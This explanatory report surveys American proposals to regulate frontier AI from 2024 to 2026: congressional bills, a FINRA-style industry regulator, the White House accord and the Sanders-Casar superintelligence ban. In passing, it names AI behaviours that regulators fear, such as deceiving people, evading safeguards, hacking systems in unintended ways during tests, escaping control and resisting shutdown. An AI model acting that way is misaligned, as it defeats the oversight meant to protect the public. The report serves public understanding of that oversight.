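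### Who would need a licence

Politico published Anthropic's own draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause on overriding state laws after critics said it went too far.

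The table compares the plans by who would need official permission to do their work.

| Proposal | Who would oversee AI | Who would need a licence | Strongest power | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Commerce, Energy, a new agency or a coordinating body | Developers | Refusing a licence to release | Led to the December 2024 bill |
| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | New office in Commerce | Nobody | Prohibiting a release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
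| S. 2938, September 2025 | Programme in Energy | Nobody | Barring release by companies that don't take part | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary in Commerce | Verifiers of the largest developers | Emergency suspension | Sent to two House committees; Trahan proposed revisions in November |
| Kill-switch bill, July 2026 | Homeland Security | Nobody | Ordering a shutdown | Introduced; Lieu was still promoting it in September |
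| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Federal government, through the courts | Nobody | Court order against an imminent catastrophe | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In negotiations on a separate bill, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their proposal would let the government block some releases and let companies challenge those decisions in court. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government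 experts.

None of these bills has become law. Those now before Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any that lapse. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm's advice to clients after large Democratic gains in the November election, predicts more congressional investigations of AI companies. Lieu has proposed a House select committee on AI if Democrats take control. Trump will remain in office until January 2029, so a bill he opposed would need two-thirds of both chambers to become law.

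## An industry-funded regulator on the FINRA model, 2026

While Congress argued over which department should oversee AI, officials in the Trump administration considered giving the job to a private body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July 2026. Both plans were modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

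### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. It can also fine or expel a firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

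FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could keep an AI model off the market would probably also need a law requiring companies to take part and a public agency to make the final decisions.

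### Mythos and the June order

The plan grew out of alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had privately complained about the government's slow response and thought a senior White House cyber official was not moving fast enough.

By May officials had drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* describes two camps. Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and his investor allies saw it as a competitive asset that the government might spoil. The drafters added a clause ruling out compulsory licensing,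 but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might become compulsory.

The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that technology companies also wanted to cut the government's pre-release access from 90 days to 14. On 21 May Trump declined to sign the order. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded him. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Lawfare noted that the draft was already voluntary and barred licensing, and concluded that the objection was to the government having "any settled role at all".

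Trump signed a less demanding version on 2 June, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. Officials and developers can choose those partners together, so that a bank or power company could strengthen its defences early.

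The order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order also gives the government no veto, and that 30 days is a limit, not a waiting period. The article adds that companies may still have a commercial reason to cooperate, since a federal review could reassure customers such as banks and defence contractors.

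### Two interventions and a promise

The government interfered with releases anyway. In June it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these measures excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Industry leaders also complained that officials were making up the process as they went along.

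On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He objected that companies would need lawyers to release a model, which would slow AI progress, and said Trump would never create such an agency, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But AI companies had just experienced some of the delays of a licensing system, without the published standards that would let them prepare, so a predictable regulator became more attractive to them, provided it was not a government agency.

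### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposes a body that would be a partnership between government and industry under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading researchers and pay for large amounts of computing.

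The body would decide which models to review by their scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, instead of by the compute used in training. This would catch a capable model trained with little compute. But like the list of abilities that Altman preferred in 2023, it could not govern training. Another drawback is that Hassabis wanted the body to update the thresholds as AI improved. If it raised the threshold on a hacking test from 80 to 90, a new model scoring 85 would escape review, although it would be as good at hacking as earlier models that had needed one.

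Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get round its safeguards. They would also check whether companies followed good practice, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning readable by people. Once the tests had proved effective, any frontier model, open or closed, would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever it came from. Weaker models would be exempt.

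At first, nobody could stop a release. Later a failed test would stop one, but Hassabis did not say who would enforce the result or how a company could appeal. The plan would therefore lead to pre-market approval, the power Andrew Tutt had wanted for an FDA for algorithms, but a private body would grant it. Unlike Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal, which offered certified companies protection from lawsuits, the plan would give developers none.

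Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasized this power. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so a supervised body could help. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without antitrust liability because Congress had given the SEC direct authority over those commissions. AI companies could not count on the same protection unless Congress gave an agency comparable authority over a slowdown.

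### The plan Bessent helped develop

Three days later, in the story that Claims Journal carried, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar regulator, which would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones and set off a fall in AI shares.

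| | Hassabis's proposal | The plan Bessent helped develop |
|---|---|---|
| Who would take part | A board including independent experts and open-source representatives | AI and Wall Street firms would help set standards; board not settled |
| Who would pay | Mostly industry | Not settled |
| What it would test | Hacking, biological and other serious dangers; deception; evasion of safeguards | Not settled |
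| Who could stop a release | Nobody at first; later, developers would need a pass for American release | Not settled |
| Who would supervise it | The federal government, with no agency named | The SEC |

The main difference was the role for Wall Street. Banks buy AI systems and fear attacks by people using AI, so they have reasons to want strict tests that sellers lack. They would help offset the sellers' influence over testing for hacking, but they have less at stake in whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

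The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor, since it regulates investments and has no special knowledge of AI. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the legal reason that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. This is overstated, because Congress has also allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, to oversee a private body that writes and enforces reliability rules for the electricity grid. That body may be a closer model for AI than FINRA, because its purpose is to prevent large accidents. Both arrangements rest on Acts of Congress, and the SEC's existing authority over brokers would not let it order a company to withhold an AI model.

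### Support from rival companies

Hassabis's proposal won unusually wide praise from the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. So did Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box, Kahn reports. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk called it a good starting point. Peers also names the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. About a month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested a framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to SiliconANGLE.

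Sacks thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. This is surprising because Hassabis openly intended the voluntary reviews to become compulsory, which Sacks had feared in May. Sacks seems to have cared more that the body would be private than how much power it would eventually have. The other endorsements are weak evidence that companies would have accepted a binding rule, because praising an essay commits no one to anything and the proposal left its hardest questions open.

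### Who would control the body

The Council on Foreign Relations published the most detailed criticism on 23 July. Its writers were Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency; Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at NIST; and Kat Duffy, who directs an AI programme at the council. They thought a body modelled on FINRA was a reasonable choice but that its success depended on details nobody had settled.

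The main worry was that industry funding would bias the regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings proved far too generous. The public majority on FINRA's board should guard against this, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities.

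FINRA's record partly supports this worry. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply fully. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities lawyers, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG's count is not neutral, since its clients may benefit from evidence against brokers, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA restricted no firms at all.

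An AI body would depend on each member much more than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If six AI companies split a $300 million budget equally, each would pay $50 million, and losing one would cost the body a sixth of its income. While membership was voluntary, a company that disliked a test result could leave, so the body could be captured without anyone acting corruptly.

The council's article proposed splitting the work into three parts. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would carry out the tests. Security researchers at RAND, for example, would work alongside a civil liberties group. The proposal's weak point is that it does not identify a large and steady enough source of outside money. Congress could solve that problem with a compulsory levy. After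 the Enron accounting scandal, it created a board to oversee auditors and funded it mainly through a fee on publicly traded companies, so that the board would not depend mainly on auditors for money.

### Access, secrecy and staff

Independence would mean little if companies could decide what the testers saw. Companies now give testers access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The council's writers therefore wanted companies to commit both money and access for several years, including access to models used only internally. This would fill a gap in Hassabis's plan, under which the body would normally see a model no more than 30 days before release. Hassabis would have encouraged companies to adopt strong security of their own, but under his plan the body would not have examined the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in that month.

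A body with early access to every leading model would also be an attractive target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. If a test showed that a model could disable a common type of water pump, publishing the full result would help attackers find the weakness, but water companies would be unprepared if it stayed secret. The council proposal suggested public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government, with the three levels set before the first such case arose.

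The regulator would struggle to hire staff who are both expert and independent, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has already had this problem. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice as director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. An industry-funded body could offer better pay than the government, but it would still have to decide whether to hire people like Burns. The council's writers proposed scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, which would help in the long run but could not provide enough staff within a year.

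### Whether the tests would be good enough

Hassabis wanted testing to become compulsory only if the tests proved effective. The council's writers doubted that the science was ready, because benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near the top, and a model can change after it passes. They preferred to certify a company's safety process and keep monitoring it, rather than certify a model once. Hassabis had anticipated part of this criticism. He wanted the body to update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass.

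The harder problem is deciding when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. Companies would pay for the body and, at first, help design the tests, so they would influence that decision, and they could gain from delay. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting voluntarily, but told Kahn's readers that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also asked for independent audits. A fixed date in law would provide such a roadmap, but the date might arrive before the tests worked.

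Tests for weapons and hacking would also leave out much of what worries the public, such as jobs and privacy. The council's paper called for seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and expressed doubt that Brussels or Tokyo would accept an American industry body's judgement. Kahn thought the size of the American market might persuade them, as many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the FDA's decisions. But those regulators trust the FDA partly because drug companies do not run it. Rules on commercial release also would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

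### The advantage of being there first

In a Roosevelt Institute article, Steele (2026) drew on the history of financial regulation to argue that a self-regulatory organisation could do part of the work but could not replace public regulation. Steele also worried about a system that favoured a few established companies and their investors. The analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's plan "self-serving".

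Hassabis answered that start-ups and universities would be exempt and that anyone could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model. He expected the title to carry prestige. As with the licensing plans of 2023, the exemption would not help a new rival at the frontier. That rival would face tests that the established companies had helped to write, and might have to show its unreleased model to a body they funded. The open-source seats on the board would help, depending on how many there were.

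Kahn concluded that FINRA might not be the best model but could be the closest thing to a regulator that the administration would accept, though even this forecast proved too optimistic.

### The draft order stalls

In August, officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. The order had stalled by the end of the month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still working out its policy and was also considering a ban on Chinese open models. The administration has not created the organisation since.

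Officials finished the review framework that the June order required, meeting the 1 August deadline. The White House confirmed this two days later and arranged a meeting with industry, but would not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It showed the document to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

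In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. They argued that secrecy helped the largest companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help companies prepare for them and might help attackers. It is harder to justify keeping the procedure secret, because a small company cannot volunteer without knowing how to apply, how long a review takes and what happens to its data.

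### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

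Under the accord, independent auditors would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended, and the companies would try to ensure that their systems did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). This addresses the summer's break-ins more directly than Hassabis's review before release would have, because the failures happened inside the companies' own tests. But the accord has no equivalent of FINRA's common rules and fines or the SEC's supervision. Each company hires its own auditor, which recreates the credit rating agencies' conflict of interest without the safeguard of a public majority like the one on FINRA's board.

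Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and it mentions possible future laws or regulations. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns against treating voluntary commitments as a permanent solution, because that could produce a decade of unenforceable promises. Hassabis had described how voluntary testing would become compulsory, but the accord sets out no such step.

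Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In October the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who during Trump's first term led the SEC, which oversees FINRA. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and announced dates for their promises, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

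| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house group to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

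The promises remain voluntary, and the White House has set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds or to delay a model that its auditor considers unsafe. The companies will write the minimum standards, so an auditor could report full compliance with standards that were too weak. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could check that against a company's records of its own tests, if the company shares them.

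## Permits and a Department of Artificial Intelligence, 2024 and 2026

Two American bills would require a company to get the government's permission before training an advanced model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the first in April 2024 as a template for legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the second in September 2026. It would also ban AI that surpasses human abilities and create a cabinet department to enforce the ban.

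In 2023, supporters of licensing had treated a licence to develop a model as a possible addition to a licence to release it. A permit to train would also cover failures before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. The 2024 bill would have required the developer to predict the model's abilities and plan what to do if the predictions proved wrong. The 2026 bill would forbid certain abilities outright.

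### The 2024 bill and its tiers

The Center first posted its draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in March 2024. The post, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), linked the draft to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had advised the State Department. The Center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lacked the right incentives to deal with the danger themselves.

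The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Its senior officials could not have owned shares in AI companies or worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years. Those rules would have guarded against regulatory capture but excluded many of the people best able to test a frontier model. The bill would also have let the administration hire quickly and pay many employees 150 percent of the usual salary, which might have made up for some of the lost expertise.

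Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill for a newsletter on AI, went through it section by section. It divided AI systems into tiers:

| Tier | Initial test | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Fewer than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, but no match with a higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop at 80 percent on any listed benchmark |
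| High concern | An ability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | The administration would write a definition within 12 months | The administration would set the conditions for deployment within 30 months |

The company in the earlier example, with 25,000 chips, would pass 10^24 operations in about 11 hours at full speed. Mowshowitz thought this threshold was too low. The monthly tests also left a gap, because a company could finish a 46-day training run after only one test.

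Specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz worried that a company could describe a powerful general model by its harmless purpose. Jules Robins, a reader who also studied the bill, raised a similar concern that a system trained only for a narrow goal, such as predicting supply and demand, might have to learn a great deal about the world to do it well.

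### Four permits and a score

The developer of a high-concern system would have needed separate permits to own the hardware, train the model, keep its weights and deploy it. Each permit would have covered only the chips, model or users it named, so a substantial change would have required a new application. The proposal exempted existing systems.

Officials would have scored each application against published criteria. For a training permit, these included:

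- the model's maximum intended abilities and why they would be safe
- a theory predicting how its abilities would develop
- a limit on compute and a timetable
- a plan for surprises, which might include halting the training and telling the government
- protection against the model escaping

To deploy a model, the developer would have had to give evidence that it was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably do what its developers intended. Officials would also have considered whether the developer could shut the model down, and whether it might speed up AI development or spread by itself.

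Three of the administration's judges, chosen at random, would have decided each application within 60 days, with help from private technical experts. A company could have appealed the decision to a board and then to court. Mowshowitz thought this gave companies too many chances to overturn a refusal, when approving a dangerous model would be the worse mistake. As Robins pointed out, the bill partly guarded against that mistake by giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was too lenient.

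Mowshowitz worried more about the scoring. A company could spend a fortune preparing to train a model without knowing what score it needed. The score would also have taken account of the applicant's reputation, so officials could have favoured established companies or refused a permit to someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk. But Mowshowitz saw no easy solution, because companies can find ways around fixed rules and officials can abuse their discretion.

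The bill told officials to weigh the benefits of open models and forbade them to reject such models automatically. Mowshowitz thought this was inconsistent with the scoring and counted five of the eight deployment criteria that an open model would have failed, including those on tracing its use and shutting it down. An honest panel would therefore have had to reject nearly every open model in the high-concern tier.

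### Penalties and emergency powers

Developers would have faced strict liability for harm, with exceptions for genuine errors. They could not have argued in their defence that they had not foreseen the model's behaviour. Matthew Scherer's 2016 plan offered lighter liability as a reward for certification, but the Center combined liability with permits.

The most serious crimes, which carried 10 to 25 years in prison, included training a model after officials had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions and lying on an application. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying was only a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz disliked this difference, which gave companies that expected a refusal a reason not to apply.

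In an emergency, the president could have suspended permits, seized model weights or halted frontier development for up to a year without Congress's agreement. Neil Chilson, who with Adam Thierer had earlier written against an "FDA for algorithms", criticised these powers in Reason. Green-Lowe replied in a *letter to the editor of reason magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

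Mowshowitz defended the emergency powers by arguing that a president who believed an AI system was an imminent threat would act anyway, and that it would be better to do so under a law. The export controls the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 support this argument. But the bill's list of powers ended by allowing any other lawful action the administrator considered necessary, which would have left courts little to enforce.

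### The critics of 2024

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the legal term for stopping speech before publication. The objection is strongest against requiring a permit to publish a model's weights, and much weaker against requiring one to operate a large collection of chips.

Chilson called it the most authoritarian technology bill of his career, and objected most to its rules on Congress's power to overturn regulations. When Congress rejects a regulation, an agency normally may not issue one that is substantially the same. The bill would have treated a regulation as different if one important threshold changed by 20 percent. If Congress had rejected a threshold of 10^25 operations, the administration could have replaced it with a stricter one of 8 × 10^24. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson on this provision and wanted it removed.

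Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, attacked a clause asking courts to rewrite any unconstitutional part of the law so that it still reduced risk as much as the Constitution allowed. Mowshowitz found the clause sensible. The clause might have had little effect, because federal courts usually regard rewriting a law as Congress's job.

An acquaintance of Mowshowitz with political experience thought the bill was professionally drafted, but that creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake. Mowshowitz thought a new agency might move faster and attract better staff, but left the question open. Overall, Mowshowitz judged the bill "forceful, flawed and thoughtful".

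The bill had no sponsor in Congress when the Center for AI Policy released it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By July the Center was asking for less. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it said the election year made major laws hard to pass and concentrated on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. In April 2025 the Center published another model bill, the Responsible AI Act, built around testing. It ran out of money and closed later that year.

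### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders came to the subject through data centres, whose construction he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting in March 2026 (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 3 September Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, citing the break-in at Hugging Face. They introduced the bill later that month as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and Ocasio-Cortez is also promoting it.

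The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause "advanced" AI until a new department had written safety rules, and leave other AI alone.

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill they introduced covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Dropping "match" narrows the ban, but neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. A model could outperform most people at law, medicine and programming but not the best experts in those fields.

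The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such characteristics. They include a system's ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, get round restrictions to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, and deployment includes use inside a company.

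A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a scientific board, would write and enforce the rules for advanced AI. Companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The secretary would decide what counted as "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology developed. Companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their computer systems and buildings, including data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

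The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company. The 2024 bill's felonies mostly applied to people who knew they were breaking the rules, but the 2026 bill's criminal penalties also cover recklessness, which generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk.

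### One training run under both bills

Suppose the company with 25,000 chips plans a run of 10^26 operations, which would take 46 days at full speed. Under the 2024 bill, a model near the frontier would be of high concern. The company would apply for permits to own its chips, train the model and keep the weights. If it applied for all three at once and the judges took the full 60 days, it would finish the model after 106 days. The deployment permit could take another 60 days, for a total of 166 days plus testing.

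If the model became much better at hacking than the company had predicted, the company would have to follow its plan for surprises. After release, the company would need another permit if the model or its users changed substantially. Any of these steps could fail, but the company would know from the start which permits it needed.

Under the 2026 bill, the company would first have to wait for the pause to end. The secretary's definition would then determine whether the planned model was advanced. If it was, the company would submit its plan, open its data centres to the department and wait for permission. Published accounts of the 2026 bill don't include a statutory period like the 60 days in the 2024 bill, so the wait is hard to estimate.

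Suppose the finished model could design better AI software than the company's own engineers. Under the 2024 bill, the judges would count this against the application to deploy it. Under the 2026 bill's wording, the company could not lawfully keep the model, even for internal use. The company might discover this ability only after training, when it would already possess a banned system. A short grace period for reporting and deleting such a model would solve this problem without weakening the ban.

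The 2024 bill might also have led to something close to a ban. In writing the rules for systems of extremely high concern, officials would have considered whether a system was mathematically proven to be aligned and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons. Mowshowitz thought no such system could pass. But the administration could have allowed one if safety methods improved, whereas only Congress could lift the 2026 ban.

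### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Reason's main objection to the 2026 bill is that it would outlaw existing AI. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both traits listed in the bill. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate it. Possession would be a crime, so the ban could extend to an engineer who had downloaded an open model with one of the traits.

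Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of its potential for medical breakthroughs. That answers the concern about the pause well, but not the one about the traits. A program that only reads X-rays would probably not be banned, but a general model that helps chemists design medicines might also help them design a poison. If the sponsors want to withdraw today's leading models, they could say so in the bill and give users time to replace them.

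Reason also criticised the drafting. "Recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, appears once in the bill without a definition. The phrase "could lead to" adds to the uncertainty. If a court treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, almost any advance in AI might qualify. Letting the secretary define "advanced" keeps the threshold from quickly becoming outdated, but a company could not be sure that a model it started developing this year would still be below the threshold next year.

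Gary Marcus, who had asked senators for an AI agency in 2023, opposed the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary but thought a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad. He also called the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and thought it neglected present harms. He preferred wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let companies develop more powerful general systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. This is essentially a permit to develop and, unlike a permanent ban, would give companies a reason to invest in safety research.

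Marcus also warned that a ban by one country would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Some in the industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His reply supports regulating American companies but leaves open what would happen if Chinese companies continued. To address this, the bill directs the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Sanders also urged President Trump to discuss limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the pause would not depend on those talks succeeding, so American companies could stop long before any foreign rival did.

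The bill would also concentrate power in the government. One secretary, whom the president could dismiss, would decide which models were advanced, inspect every leading company's data centres and control when the pause ended. An administration that disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving the rules unfinished, while a friendly one could write weak rules and end it quickly. Sanders replies that a few companies already hold too much power. When he proposed the data centre moratorium, he said that "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy. Moving those decisions to an elected government makes them more accountable, but the government could still abuse its power. A deadline for the rules and a quick right of appeal would help with both dangers.

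### Support and prospects

Cappelletti reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

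The Republican-controlled Congress was never likely to pass the bill. Democrats will have a majority in the new Congress in January 2027, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top their agenda on the first day. Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining support but that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will back it. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

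In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. This narrower scope would remove many of the disputes over traits such as deception, but legislators would still have to define recursive self-improvement. AI companies routinely use their models to write code, so the law would need to distinguish ordinary programming help from a model that designs its successor. Inspectors would also need to see how companies work internally. Casar did not mention a new department when he described the bill, and without one, an existing agency would have to carry out the inspections.
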